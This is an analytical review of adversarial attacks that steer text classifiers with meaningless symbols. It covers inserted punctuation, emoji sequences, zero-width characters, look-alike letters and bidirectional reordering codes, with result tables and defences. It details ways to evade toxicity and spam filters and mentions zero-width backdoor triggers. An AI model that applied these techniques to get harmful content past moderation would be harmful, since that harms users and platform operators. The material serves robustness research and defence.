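### Differences between the marks

Formento and colleagues also ran the attack with one mark at a time. The table gives BERT's accuracy on film reviews after each attack; it was 83.8% before. The first column of results is for an attack that tries every position in a word, the second is for one that tries a single random position, and the third is for an attack in the style of Zéroe at p = 0.8, which breaks words at random without running the classifier.

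| Inserted | Every position tried | One random position | No search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 18.4% | 36.2% | 50.0% |
| Comma | 18.4% | 35.8% | 58.0% |
| Apostrophe | 19.6% | 39.0% | 47.8% |
| Hyphen | 33.4% | 47.2% | 75.0% |
| Random letters | – | – | 50.4% |

With 500 texts, accuracies near 20% have a standard error of just under two points, so the full stop, comma and apostrophe are indistinguishable in the first column. The hyphen is clearly weaker. In the last column, random letters did as much damage as full stops and nearly as much as apostrophes. Random letters can't benefit from any symbol's label information, so breaking the word is enough to explain errors on this scale.

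The position also matters a great deal. Trying every position instead of a single random one roughly halved the remaining accuracy under full stops, commas and apostrophes. These marks split a word into the same pieces wherever they appear in the sentence, but some splits leave more harmful pieces than others. For example, "withou't" leaves the piece "with".

A difference in search complicates the claim that inserting punctuation is more effective than altering letters. On film reviews, the original DeepWordBug, which alters letters, reduced BERT's accuracy to 43.2%, compared with 19.6% for inserted apostrophes. But DeepWordBug considers only four candidates per word, while the punctuation attack considers every position. When positions were chosen at random, apostrophes reduced accuracy to 39.0%, and hyphens were less effective than DeepWordBug, at 47.2%.

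In a fairer comparison, the researchers inserted each letter of the alphabet under the same limits on queries and altered words. On BERT, the full stop beat the letters by 4.2 to 8.2 points and the apostrophe by 1.2 to 5.2 points. The hyphen was slightly behind *b*, *l*, *n* and *x* in their figures, although they write that all four marks beat every letter. On the duplicate questions, most letters did slightly more damage to BERT than the marks did.

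The LSTM gives the clearest evidence that the choice of mark can be irrelevant. When the attack ran without a search at p = 0.8, the apostrophe, the comma, the full stop, a mixture of marks, and random letters all left it with the same accuracy. With the search, the apostrophe and the comma again gave identical results, including the average number of queries. This is probably because the LSTM looks up whole words, so "withou't" and "withou,t" both become the same unknown word. Only the hyphen gave a different result, leaving accuracy 18 points higher in the attack without a search. The tokenizer may split words at hyphens, producing some pieces that are in the LSTM's vocabulary.

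BERT does receive the marks. WordPiece cuts a word into the same pieces whether the mark is a hyphen or a comma, so if both are in the same place, any difference in the shift must come from the marks' own vectors. The hyphen's weaker effect is therefore good evidence that BERT treats it differently from a comma, but the difference may have nothing to do with sentiment. A hyphen usually joins two parts of an expression, as in "well-acted", while a comma usually separates what is on either side of it, so BERT may have learned to process hyphenated parts together.

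How often a mark appears inside words does not explain the results by itself. In the film reviews, 718 of the 1,007 hyphens and 922 of the 1,073 apostrophes were inside words, while full stops and commas almost never were. If frequency alone explained the results, the apostrophe should have been about as harmless as the hyphen, but it did nearly as much damage as the comma. This may be because the apostrophe usually separates an ending from the rest of the word, as in "didn't" or "film's". That is a guess about what BERT has learned, and nobody has tested it on these data.

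To find label information in such differences, an experimenter would have to insert each mark into the same gaps of the same words and compare the margins for each class. Accuracies measured after a search can't show this, because the search has already picked the most harmful position for each mark. The hyphen might carry more label information than the comma even though it lowers accuracy less.

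### How people read the altered texts

An attack like this matters only if people can still read the text. Formento and colleagues ran four small tests, each with two unpaid reviewers from a university lab.

For three of the tests, two native English-speaking students read 100 film reviews altered with hyphens and apostrophes. They labeled 98% of the reviews correctly and agreed almost perfectly (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.960). They also rated every altered review as similar to its original. Given the number of reviews and the close agreement, it is safe to say that the marks did not change the sentiment.

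The grammar ratings are much less useful. The study reports an average of 3.14 out of 5 for the original reviews and 4.43 for the altered ones. Stray apostrophes should lower the score, so the two figures may be swapped. Either way, the raters agreed only moderately on one set (alpha 0.459) and no better than chance on the other (−0.004). The researchers consider the test unreliable.

The fourth test measured reading speed. Two other people each read aloud lists of 36 separate words, following a procedure that clinicians use to diagnose reading difficulties. The attack without a search had altered the words at p = 0.8, so most of them contained several insertions.

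| Inserted | Words per minute | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.6 | 0% |
| Apostrophes only | 63.4 | 1.4% |
| Mixed punctuation | 32.5 | 6.2% |
| Random letters | 7.0 | 71.4% |

Apostrophes slowed the readers by about a quarter, while random letters made most of the words unreadable. Both did similar damage to BERT in the attack without a search, so apostrophes are the better choice for an attacker who wants people to understand the text. Two readers are too few to estimate these speeds precisely, but a ninefold difference between apostrophes and letters is unlikely to come from one reader's peculiarities. The test is weaker evidence about the searched attack, which puts only one mark in a word and leaves most of the sentence unchanged.

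Words with inserted punctuation remain readable, but Formento and colleagues describe the changes as "very noticeable to a human". A moderator who saw "withou't" would understand it and probably suspect a typing error or a trick. The altered reviews had a semantic similarity score of 1.00, compared with 0.82 for TextFooler's, although this score is unreliable for symbols.

### Defences and what they cost

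The simplest defence is to delete all punctuation before the classifier reads the text. This turns "withou't" back into "without" and cancels the attack completely, but it also turns "well-acted" into "wellacted" and removes marks that carried useful information. Formento and colleagues measured the cost in accuracy on ordinary texts, along with the cost of two milder versions:

| Model and dataset | Delete all | Delete inside words | Delete inside words, except hyphens and apostrophes |
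|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews | 2.6 points | 1.2 | 0 |
| LSTM, film reviews | 4.2 | 2.8 | 0 |
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| BERT, SNLI | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| BERT, QNLI | 4.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| BERT, QQP | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Much of the drop in score from deleting all punctuation comes from the mismatch between training and use. When the researchers trained BERT further on film reviews without punctuation, it scored 84.7%, compared with 85.3% for a version trained for just as long with punctuation. That difference is no larger than the variation they report for each score. On the two implication datasets, the drop after further training was about 1.3 points, which might matter to an operator.

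Deleting marks only inside words removes less legitimate punctuation than deleting every mark, but it is easy to get around. An attacker can type a space after the mark, which puts it at the end of a fragment, where the filter doesn't delete it. A filter that also spares hyphens and apostrophes removes almost no legitimate punctuation, because nearly all legitimate marks inside words are of these two kinds, but attackers can then use them. Even deleting every mark doesn't stop an attacker who puts a space inside a word. In the 2017 test, spacing out the letters of one offensive word lowered a phrase's score from 79% to 17%.

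The researchers also required the attack to get past LanguageTool, a grammar checker that can reject texts with obvious errors. BERT's after-attack accuracy on film reviews rose from 18.4% to 80.0% for commas and from 18.4% to 71.2% for full stops. Hyphens and apostrophes got past the checker more often, leaving accuracies of 66.8% and 65.6%. On SNLI, these two marks cut BERT's accuracy from 91.2% to about 52% despite the checker. An operator using the checker would also lose some honest contributions, because people who write to websites make grammatical mistakes too, and the accuracy figures don't include this loss.

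The spelling and grammar checker also changes which attack works best. With the checker in place, DeepWordBug, which alters letters and uses the classifier's scores, reduced BERT's accuracy on film reviews to 77.8%. Randomly placed apostrophes reduced it to 70.0% without any access to the classifier. Spelling and grammar tools look for wrong letters and seem more likely to miss misplaced apostrophes.

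Adversarial training made little difference. The researchers enlarged the film-review training set by 20% by adding attacked reviews, then trained BERT on it for four passes. After-attack accuracy rose from 29.4% to 36.8% for hyphens and from 17.0% to 23.4% for apostrophes, so BERT still misclassified most attacked reviews. Its accuracy on ordinary reviews hardly changed. The LSTM's after-attack accuracy rose by only about two points.

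Punctuation inside words is harder to train away than padding. A padding symbol always has the same vector, so a developer can train a model to stop responding to it. A mark inside a word produces different pieces depending on the word and the mark's position, so training on "sup-erb" helps little with "dread-ful". Hosseini and colleagues had already objected that nobody could train a system on all variants of every word. Eger and Benz found that RoBERTa gained an average of 16, 20 and 12 points on their three tasks when it trained on the same kind of misspelling it later faced, but only 4, 10 and 9 points when it trained on all the other kinds. The smaller gains are more realistic, because a developer rarely knows which attack is coming.

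### Later attacks and larger models

Attackers have since become better at finding the right character to change. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) introduces Charmer, an attack that searches for the best positions in the text at each step. It succeeded on close to 100% of its attempts against models like BERT and also against Llama-2, a large language model from Meta. It got past defences that try to recognise the intended word before the classifier reads it, and past adversarial training with altered tokens. Training with Charmer's own examples did improve robustness to character changes, which suggests that adversarial training can do better than the weak results of 2023.

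Charmer's success on Llama-2 shows that size alone doesn't protect a model from a thorough search. However, Charmer is a general character-level attack, so its success rate doesn't isolate the effect of punctuation. Llama-2 dates from 2023 and is several generations behind current models.

An unfamiliar spelling can mislead a model even if the model doesn't split words into pieces. In *Attacking interpretable NLP systems*, Abdukhamidov, Abuhmed and colleagues (2025) replaced characters with look-alikes that the model was unlikely to know. They changed an average of two characters per text, chosen with the help of explanation tools that highlight the words behind a prediction. The attack succeeded 80% of the time on BERT and 79% on CANINE, which reads characters directly instead of using a subword vocabulary.

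One can test separately whether large language models have trouble with fragments at all, by changing how a word is split into tokens but not its spelling. "Without" is normally one token, but a vocabulary that contains *with* and *out* also allows it to be entered as two. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and Ahia, 2025) tested language models on such unusual splits, which the models had never encountered in training. The models handled them better than one might expect, and stronger models tended to do better. Performance got worse as the split moved further from the normal one.

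Some unusual splits even helped. Splitting text into single characters improved results on tasks such as string manipulation by up to 14%, and grouping the digits of large numbers from the right improved arithmetic by 33%. The models seemed to treat the split words as misspelled but still interpret them correctly. Models with only initial training tended to copy the apparent misspellings and write nonsense, while those trained further replied fluently.

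This weakens the fragmentation explanation for large models. If a model can recover "without" from *with* and *out*, splitting the word does not by itself destroy the evidence. An inserted apostrophe also changes the string and adds a token, so these results don't show that the same models would read "withou't" correctly. But if a strong model can recover the word from its fragments and still changes its answer when a mark appears between them, the mark itself is a more plausible cause than it was for BERT.

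*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) describes a way to make this comparison. It represents each possible split of a text as a path through a diagram whose points are positions in the text and whose lines are tokens. A seven-letter word has six gaps, each of which can be cut or not, so it has at most 2⁶ = 64 splits, and fewer if some pieces are missing from the vocabulary. The method samples the splits with equal probability and compares the model's outputs. Because the text is identical each time, any difference comes from the cuts alone. As the title states, models are not equally robust across languages. Formento and colleagues tested only English, so the damage they measured may be larger or smaller in other languages.

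## Meaningless symbols and invisible ones

The apostrophe in "withou't" is easy to see but tells the reader nothing. A zero-width space, a character that takes up no room on the screen, could split the same word without the reader noticing. Descriptions of attacks often call both kinds of symbol "imperceptible", although being meaningless and being invisible are separate properties. A symbol can have either one without the other:

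| | Adds nothing to the meaning | Changes the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | A stray hyphen after a sentence | The comma in "Let's eat, grandma" |
| Invisible | A zero-width space between two English words | A code that reverses the order of digits on the screen |

The last cell is possible because Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes invisible codes for mixing English with right-to-left languages such as Hebrew and Arabic. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) puts such a code in front of an account number stored as "4321". The screen shows "1234", but a translation program that works from the stored text returns a French sentence about account 4321.

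An attack exposes a mistake only if the correct label stays the same after the edit. An invisible edit almost certainly meets this condition, because people label what they see. If the added mark is visible, someone has to check that the label still applies.

### Marks that change the correct label

Adding or removing a symbol can change what a text means, and a classifier may then be right to change its label. A question mark after "You paid the bill" turns a statement into a question, so a classifier that separates the two should change its label. Without its comma, "Let's eat, grandma" proposes eating the grandmother, and a filter for violent language could reasonably give it a higher score. An eye-rolling emoji after "What a brilliant plan" usually means that the writer thinks the opposite. A sentiment classifier that switches from "positive" to "negative" then gives the better answer,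 but the switch would lower its after-attack accuracy.

Whether a mark is meaningless also depends on the task. An exclamation mark can make a news report sound more alarmed without changing its topic, so it is evidence for an emotion classifier but meaningless for a topic classifier.

*Let's Eat Grandma* (Karami, Mosallanezhad and colleagues, 2021) measured how much BERT's vector for a sentence changes when the punctuation is removed. Without its comma, "No, investments will be made in United States" means the opposite, yet the cosine similarity between the two versions was 0.96. The similarity ranged from 0.96 to 0.99 across six sentences whose meaning depends on the punctuation, and from 0.97 to 0.99 across six whose meaning does not. The score barely separates the two groups, so a high similarity is poor evidence that a punctuation attack has left the correct label unchanged.

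The mark can also change the prediction even when the similarity is high. A similarity of 0.96 corresponds to an angle of 16 degrees between the two vectors. In BERT's output layer, the prediction depends only on which side of a flat boundary the text's vector lies. A 16-degree turn in the right direction can therefore change the prediction for any text whose vector started within 16 degrees of the boundary.

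Punctuation seems to make little difference to BERT's accuracy on ordinary reviews. Karami and colleagues found that BERT classified IMDB film reviews with 92.3% accuracy without punctuation and 92.1% with it, and that accuracy on Yelp reviews was the same either way. Adding a component that processes each sentence's grammatical structure raised the IMDB figure to 94.6%. They attribute the gain to better use of punctuation, but it may have come from grammatical information the component supplies that is unrelated to punctuation.

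### Changing a single mark

Wang, Du and colleagues, in *Punctuation-level Attack*, a paper presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, allow the attacker to change one punctuation mark and no words. There are four ways to do it. The number of possible edits depends on the number of tokens in the text (n), the number of marks already there (t), and the number of marks the attacker can choose from (k):

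| Operation | What the attacker does | Possible edits |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Adds a mark | k × n |
| Displacement | Moves an existing mark | n × t |
| Deletion | Removes a mark | t |
| Replacement | Swaps a mark for another | k × t |

Trying every edit takes many queries, so the researchers also built a method that submits only one altered text. In outline, it works as follows:

1. The attacker collects the target classifier's labels for a set of training texts and trains a substitute model to imitate them.
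2. For a new text, the attacker runs the substitute once to get a vector for the text. Combining this with a vector for each mark and a vector for each position gives an approximate vector for every possible edit, without running the model on each altered text.
3. A second model, trained on earlier successes and failures, compares each of these vectors with the original text's vector and estimates whether the edit will change the label. The attacker submits the edit with the highest score.

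The researchers call this a "zero query" attack. That is true of the new text, but the first step does query the target.

They tested it on three tasks. CoLA asks whether a sentence is linguistically acceptable, QQP whether two questions mean the same, and WANLI how one sentence relates logically to another. These are the shares of texts on which the label changed:

| Dataset and model | Insertion, one attempt | Insertion, all tried | Displacement, all tried | Deletion, all tried | Replacement, all tried |
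|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA, ELECTRA | 67.4% | 90.8% | 80.4% | 5.9% | 74.6% |
| CoLA, XLM-R | 28.8% | 93.7% | 80.7% | 5.9% | 20.2% |
| QQP, DistilBERT (first version) | 14.7% | 47.2% | 26.8% | 6.0% | 19.7% |
| QQP, DistilBERT (second version) | 8.7% | 48.2% | 23.4% | 7.0% | 29.7% |
| WANLI, RoBERTa | 8.4% | 66.7% | 26.1% | 6.2% | 45.8% |
| WANLI, DeBERTa | 15.3% | 80.1% | 38.4% | 9.0% | 54.8% |

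The CoLA results are the most dramatic and the hardest to interpret. One example is a sentence about public opinion of a man named Klaus, which ends "even though the courts didn't actually find, Klaus guilty of murder." The classifier rated it acceptable with 99.7% confidence. With an extra comma before "of murder", it rated the sentence unacceptable with 96.6% confidence. Many editors would agree with the second rating, because the task is to judge whether a sentence is well formed and a misplaced comma makes it less so.

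Displacement has the same problem. The CoLA sentences average 1.15 punctuation marks each, so the mark that moves is presumably the final full stop in most cases. Moving it to the middle cuts the sentence in two and leaves the end without a full stop. It isn't surprising that this changed about 80% of the labels, even with only about 12 possible edits per sentence, and many of the new labels may be right.

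A fairer example replaces the comma before "Klaus" with the wide comma used in Chinese text. The wide comma looks almost the same and doesn't change the sentence's structure, but the classifier rated the new sentence unacceptable with 98.8% confidence.

Wang and colleagues argue that changing a mark has little effect on how people understand a text because all the words stay the same. They report no test in which people labelled the altered texts, and their own image experiment shows why one was needed. The prompt "a professional photograph of an astronaut riding a triceratops" produced a picture of both. When the researchers added a full stop after "astronaut", the picture had no triceratops. The first sentence of the new prompt mentions only an astronaut, so the image generator arguably followed the prompt.

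The QQP results are more convincing, since a stray mark rarely changes whether two questions ask the same thing. But the attack could try an average of 958 insertions per pair. If each had an independent 1 in 1,500 chance of changing the label, trying them all would succeed on 47% of pairs. The real chances are not independent, because edits to a borderline text tend to succeed together. Still, a high success rate after an exhaustive search can come from many weak effects, even if no mark reliably shifts the margin.

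A single guess succeeded on 14.7% of pairs for one of the QQP models, so the harmful combinations of text, mark and position are somewhat predictable. This doesn't show that the marks carry information about the label, because the guess depends on the whole text and the results aren't separated by class.

The researchers attribute the effect to the way an inserted mark moves all the later tokens by one position. By their count, an insertion at position i disturbs n − i + 2 tokens, while changing a word disturbs only one. The count comes from a simplified network in which every position has its own weight. Models like BERT apply the same weights at every position, and a word that moves keeps its own vector, so moving many words by one place may well matter less than changing one of them.

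They also argue that enough insertions will eventually fool any model, because the probability that every candidate fails tends to zero. This follows only if each candidate has its own chance of success. A classifier that deletes punctuation before processing the text gives the same answer for every candidate.

Wang and colleagues describe the 2021 attack by Formento, Ng and Foo as adding fifty tildes after the text. If so, the symbols are meaningless but easy to see. Fifty extra tokens could also dilute a short review considerably.

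### Emoji sequences

*Emoti-Attack* (Zhang, 2025) leaves a text's words and punctuation unchanged and puts one sequence of emoji before the text and another after it. The sequences can also contain emoticons typed with ordinary characters, such as ":)". A generator model first learns to produce sequences that match the sentiment of a text. It then trains by trial and error, with rewards for changing the target classifier's label and for varying the sequences.

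The method requires both sequences to have the same sentiment as the text, according to a separate sentiment model. These are the success rates when the attacker could try up to 30 candidates per text:

| Model | GoEmotions (texts labelled by emotion) | Tweet Emoji (tweets and their emoji) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 87.5% | 90.6% |
| RoBERTa | 96.1% | 95.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.7% | 95.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 85.7% | 90.1% |
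| GPT-4o | 79.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| Gemini-Exp-1206 | 83.3% | 90.4% |

With a single candidate, the attack on BERT succeeded for 73.1% of the GoEmotions texts and 40.5% of the tweets. The last five models in the table are large language models from 2024, which are much less capable than current ones.

Zhang reports a "perturbation rate" of zero in every test, but this only means that no words changed. The emoji can hardly count as meaningless, because the method selects them by their sentiment. They add evidence about the writer's feelings, which are what the classifier is meant to identify.

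Emoji that match a text's sentiment may still change which label is correct. GoEmotions has many fine-grained categories, so a thank-you note followed by hearts and laughing faces is still positive, but a person might now label it love or amusement instead of gratitude. The problem with the tweets is simpler. If the task is to predict which emoji the writer used, as it usually is with this kind of data, the added emoji are direct evidence for an answer.

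Zhang reports no human labels for the altered texts and no comparison with random emoji. The comparison matters because an attack succeeds whenever the prediction changes, and with many similar categories and 30 attempts, almost any addition would change some predictions. A better test of meaningless emoji would use emoji unrelated to the task, such as a paperclip or a traffic light, and have people label the texts again.

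"Steering Text Classifiers with Meaningless Symbols" also claims that a suitable sequence exists for any text because the number of possible combinations is huge. A classifier that removes emoji is a counterexample, as with punctuation. The experiments show that these models respond strongly to emoji, which gives an operator who wants labels to depend only on the words a reason to remove them. However, the experiments provide very little evidence about symbols that carry no meaning.

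### Four kinds of hidden edit

Invisible edits avoid most of this trouble. *Fall of Giants* (2021) recounts that in 2018 a security company found phishers putting zero-width characters into web addresses to get past Microsoft's email protection. It then used these characters against commercial text-analysis services. It lists 24 of them and traces the effect to the indexing stage, where a program turns pieces of text into numbers.

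A few months later, Boucher and colleagues set out four kinds of edit:

- **Invisible characters**, such as the zero-width space, go between letters or words.
- **Look-alikes** (homoglyphs) replace a letter with one from another alphabet. The Cyrillic "а" looks like the Latin "a" but has a different number.
- **Reorderings** store the letters in the wrong order and add direction codes that put them right on the screen.
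- **Deletions** add a letter followed by a backspace character, which removes it from view.

The attacker needs to see the system's output but not its internals. For each text, a search starts with 32 random combinations of edits, then mixes the better ones for up to ten rounds. The researchers allowed at most five edits in the main experiments. An invisible-character edit uses one character, while a reordering uses ten.

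In one of their examples, a toxicity classifier gave "You are a coward and a fool" a score of 96.8%. After they added hidden deletions, the score was 8.2%, though the sentence looked the same. Here are their main results for classifiers:

| System | Task | Highest effect with up to five edits | Effect of invisible characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM Toxic Content Classifier | Detecting toxic comments | Performance fell by up to 75% | None |
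| RoBERTa | Logical relation between two sentences | Chosen label in 80.0% of cases | Yes |
| BERT | Finding names and their types | Chosen label in 90.2% of cases | None |
| DistilBERT | Labelling emotions | Chosen label in 79.2% of cases | None |

Boucher and colleagues also tested Google's Perspective and the translation services of Google and Microsoft, and found every system vulnerable to at least three of the four kinds of hidden edits. Against RoBERTa, up to ten hidden edits worked about as well as five older attacks that visibly change the text.

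The success rates for a chosen label need some adjustment. For RoBERTa, the researchers targeted each of the three possible labels, including the correct one, so about 33% of the attempts would succeed without any edit. If all of those still succeed, an overall rate of 80% means the attack reached a wrong label about 70% of the time. For BERT, the researchers used a fairly lenient standard, counting an attempt as successful if any token in the sentence received the chosen label.

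The attacker did almost as well seeing only RoBERTa's final label (79.6%) as seeing its scores (80.0%). A search can evidently steer an individual text in a chosen direction even with very little feedback.

None of this shows that a particular hidden character carries label information. The search starts over for each text, and the edits can damage important words. The toxicity tests used only toxic texts, so they had no second class for checking the direction of the shift. The experiments also did not measure the effect of adding the same zero-width character to the end of every text. That would be the cleanest version of the padding experiment, because no reader could object that the symbol had changed the text's meaning.

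### When a character is really invisible

Whether a character is invisible depends on the program that displays the text. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested the 235 characters in Unicode's "control" and "format" categories in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet-style file. Only 130 were invisible in all three, and even these may appear as a space or a symbol in some browsers or editors. An attacker who wants to fool a moderator therefore needs to know what software the moderator uses.

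Deletions are particularly fragile. *Most Text-Based ML Systems Are Broken*, a plain-language summary of the *Bad Characters* research, notes that they display as intended only in some settings. Copying and pasting can also defeat them, because most systems don't copy the deleted text, so the attacker usually has to send the hidden characters directly to the classifier.

Some look-alike characters are indistinguishable from the original letters, while others are visibly different but still readable. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (Eger, Şahin and colleagues, 2019), which came before *Bad Characters*, replaced letters at random with similar-looking ones. The easiest version added an accent or other small mark to a letter, such as "ĉ" for "c". Harder versions used characters that looked less like the original letter.

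Six people with native or near-native English then tried to restore the original sentences. In the easiest version they restored 75% of sentences exactly, slightly more than the 72.5% they copied exactly from unchanged text. The researchers suggest that the unchanged text happened to contain fewer quotation marks, which people often copied wrongly, so the comparison means little. Even when the program replaced about 80% of the letters in the harder versions, people recovered at least 93% of the characters on average. The performance of the tested language models fell by up to 82%.

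This test checks whether people can recover the words, which is stricter than asking them for a label. But anyone would still notice a page full of accents, just as they would notice the stray apostrophes that readers coped with in the reading-speed test.

### What reaches the model

A hidden character can affect a classifier only if it gets past the preprocessing. BERT's tokenizer and RoBERTa's handle it in opposite ways.

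BERT's tokenizer cleans text before splitting it into words. The published code deletes characters in the control and format categories, apart from ordinary spacing such as tabs and line breaks. A zero-width space inside "superb" is therefore removed, and the classifier receives the ordinary word.

Computers store each character as one or more bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. A zero-width space takes three bytes (226, 128 and 139). RoBERTa's tokenizer is byte-level. Its vocabulary has an entry for every possible byte, so it can represent any character without an "unknown" token. The zero-width space becomes one to three tokens, depending on whether the vocabulary also has entries for combinations of those bytes.

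The results in *Bad Characters* fit this difference. Invisible characters affected RoBERTa but not BERT or DistilBERT. Boucher and colleagues suggest that where the characters had no effect, either the tokenizer ignores them or the models learned about them from training data. They consider the first explanation more likely for IBM's classifier. It also better explains a complete absence of effect, because a character with a vector would probably change at least a few borderline predictions.

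Deleting the codes does not repair the other kinds of edit, as the word "fool" shows:

| Edit | Stored text | After deleting control and format characters |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible character | fo + zero-width space + ol | fool |
| Look-alike | f + Cyrillic о + ol | The Cyrillic letter is still there |
| Reordering | Direction codes around "loof" | loof |
| Deletion | fox + backspace + ol | foxol |

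In the last two rows, the cleaning step removes the codes that made the text look right but leaves the altered text in place. This explains why BERT was robust to invisible characters but vulnerable to the other three kinds.

*Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) used the same kinds of edit against a BERT classifier that checks claims against evidence. The edits often altered the words that mattered most to the claim, such as names and main verbs. The paper's explanation is that the characters are missing from the model's vocabulary, so the tokenizer marks the edited words as unknown or splits them into the wrong pieces. This makes sense for look-alikes, but it would apply to zero-width characters only if the tokenizer kept them, which BERT's normally does not.

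Any result about how invisible characters affect BERT therefore depends on the exact software around the model. Replacing the standard tokenizer with a faster one that skips the cleaning could make a previously harmless character harmful. The backdoors with zero-width triggers described earlier also work only if the trigger survives preprocessing, both in training and in use.

### Cleaning and rendering the text

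Deleting all invisible characters is the obvious defence, and it does little harm to English text. But Persian spelling uses the zero-width non-joiner, and the zero-width joiner holds some compound emoji together, so deleting them can alter legitimate text. *Most Text-Based ML Systems Are Broken* therefore warns that a defence suited to English may be wrong for a multilingual search engine. If an operator has to keep the characters, Boucher and colleagues recommend giving them their own vocabulary entries. This avoids unknown tokens, but it also gives each character a vector that could pick up label information in training.

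For reorderings and deletions, the program has to apply the codes before removing them. It puts the letters in the order the screen would show them and deletes whatever a backspace would delete. An operator can also reject texts with these codes or show a warning, since ordinary messages rarely need a backspace character.

Look-alikes are harder to handle. A table that converts each unusual letter to its common counterpart would work, but Unicode had more than 140,000 characters when *Bad Characters* appeared, so such a table is difficult to complete. Unicode's standard compatibility normalisation is only a partial substitute. It turns the wide Chinese comma into an ordinary one, which would undo that example of a replaced mark, but it doesn't change the Cyrillic "а" because that letter belongs to another alphabet. Converting every Cyrillic "а" to a Latin one would damage Russian text.

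Boucher and colleagues therefore tried a more general method. Their program draws the text as an image, then reads it with optical character recognition (OCR), so the classifier or translator receives only what was visible. They tested this on an English–French translation model, using 500 attacked sentences for each kind of edit. The method stopped all the attacks that used invisible characters, reorderings or deletions, and most of those that used look-alikes.

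The method can make translations worse even when nobody is attacking, because OCR sometimes misreads ordinary text. The translation score on unaltered sentences fell by 6.2%. Drawing and reading every text also takes computing time. The researchers designed the attacked sentences for a system without OCR, so an attacker who knew about the extra step might do better by choosing look-alikes that the OCR program tends to misread.

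Rendering also does not remove visible symbols. A stray hyphen or a row of tildes appears in the image, and a good OCR program will copy it. The defence makes the model's input match what the reader sees, but a classifier can still respond to a meaningless mark that is visible to the reader.

### Training on hidden edits

Developers can instead train the classifier on altered texts. Eger and colleagues tried this for look-alike letters. They also tried rules for restoring the original text and character vectors based on the letters' shapes. All three methods helped substantially, but performance was still worse than on clean text.

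More recently, *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested spam filtering in three messaging apps and several online services and downloadable models. The researchers used only edits they had confirmed would survive delivery by a real phone network, and sent the messages to the apps from a newly registered SIM card so that the sender's reputation would not affect the results. Every system missed more than 5% of unaltered spam, and all were vulnerable to altered messages.

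They then trained their own classifiers on some kinds of altered spam and tested them on others. The improvement carried over almost completely to similar edits, but a substantial gap remained for different ones, such as look-alikes. Eger and Benz saw a similar drop when going from one kind of misspelling to another, probably because a new kind of edit produces tokens the model has not seen.

They propose defending with several classifiers that use different tokenizers and designs. Earlier work they cite found that the tokenizer matters most in whether a text that fools one model also fools another. For example, one tokenizer may turn a zero-width space into tokens while another discards it. The best protection came from a "minority" rule, under which a message counts as spam even if only a minority of the classifiers flag it.

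The rule catches more altered spam, but it also blocks more honest messages, because mistakes by only a few classifiers are enough to block one. Salman and colleagues therefore recommend different settings for different traffic. Wrongly blocking a bank's login code is a serious error, so such messages need a rule with fewer false alarms. A stricter filter makes sense where most of the traffic is marketing.

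## Label information learned from training data

Ordinary training can teach a classifier to rely on a meaningless symbol, though training on altered texts can teach it to disregard one. If a symbol appears more often in favourable reviews, the classifier can lower its training loss by counting the symbol as evidence for "positive". This is the simplest explanation for why a meaningless symbol steers predictions. People were testing spam filters for the same weakness by 2004.

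### Filters that count words

Many early spam filters counted how often each word appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. They treated the words in a new message as independent pieces of evidence and added them up. Applied to reviews, with equal numbers of positive and negative ones, the method gives

margin = sum over all tokens of ln(frequency in positive reviews / frequency in negative reviews)

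In 2004 John Graham-Cumming padded spam with random words, but the filter he was testing let through only 0.04% of it. He then sent one user 10,000 padded messages, each with a hidden image that let him detect when the message had arrived. From the results he identified a small set of words that could get spam through. The same year, Wittel and Wu got spam past a filter called SpamBayes by adding 50 common English words, but the attack failed against another filter, CRM114. Critics objected that Wittel and Wu's test messages lacked most of the header information that such filters use.

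In 2005 Lowd and Meek found that adding random or common words to spam did not help it get past a word-counting filter, but adding words more typical of legitimate mail did. Both additions lengthened the messages equally, so the words' association with the label must have made the difference.

A symbol can work in the same way. Suppose it appears once in each of 400 training reviews, 240 of them positive. If the two classes are the same size, its weight is ln(240/160) = 0.41. Five copies add 2.03, just enough to make a margin of −2.0 positive. A filter that only records whether a token is present would add 0.41 however many copies the attacker typed.

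### Why a transformer may respond differently

BERT and most of the other models discussed here are transformers, which mix information between tokens through a mechanism called attention. Transformers don't necessarily add up evidence in this way, for several reasons.

Attention divides a fixed total among all tokens, so each added copy of a symbol takes attention from the earlier copies as well as from the words, and raises the symbol's combined share by less than the previous copy did. For example, if one copy gets 10% of the attention in some part of the network, five copies together get 5/14, or 36%, rather than 50%.

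The effect of a symbol can also depend on the words around it. A classifier that only counts words gives a weight of zero to an exclamation mark that appears equally often in positive and negative reviews. But a transformer can learn that the mark strengthens the sentiment of the surrounding words, which raises some margins and lowers others.

Training also gives little weight to redundant clues. If the symbol is common in positive reviews only because those reviews also contain "superb", the classifier can label them correctly without it. A word counter would count both clues in full. The 0.41 figure is therefore useful for illustrating the mechanism but is a poor forecast of what BERT would do.

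### Testing for a correlation

A share of 60% could be chance. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, test for this with the usual statistic for a proportion:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here p̂ is the observed share of texts containing the token that have the label, p₀ is the share expected if the token is unrelated to the label, and n is how often the token appears. For the symbol in the example, z = (0.60 − 0.50) / √(0.25/400) = 4.0.

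A token with no real correlation to the label reaches a z-score of 4.0 about once in 30,000 cases. Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words, so they corrected for the number of tests, which raises the threshold to near 5. If 60% of the reviews containing a symbol had the same label, the symbol would need to appear in about 615 reviews to reach that threshold.

The statistic also measures something different from the weight:

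| Reviews with the symbol | Positive | Share | z | Weight per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 24 | 60% | 1.3 | 0.41 |
| 400 | 240 | 60% | 4.0 | 0.41 |
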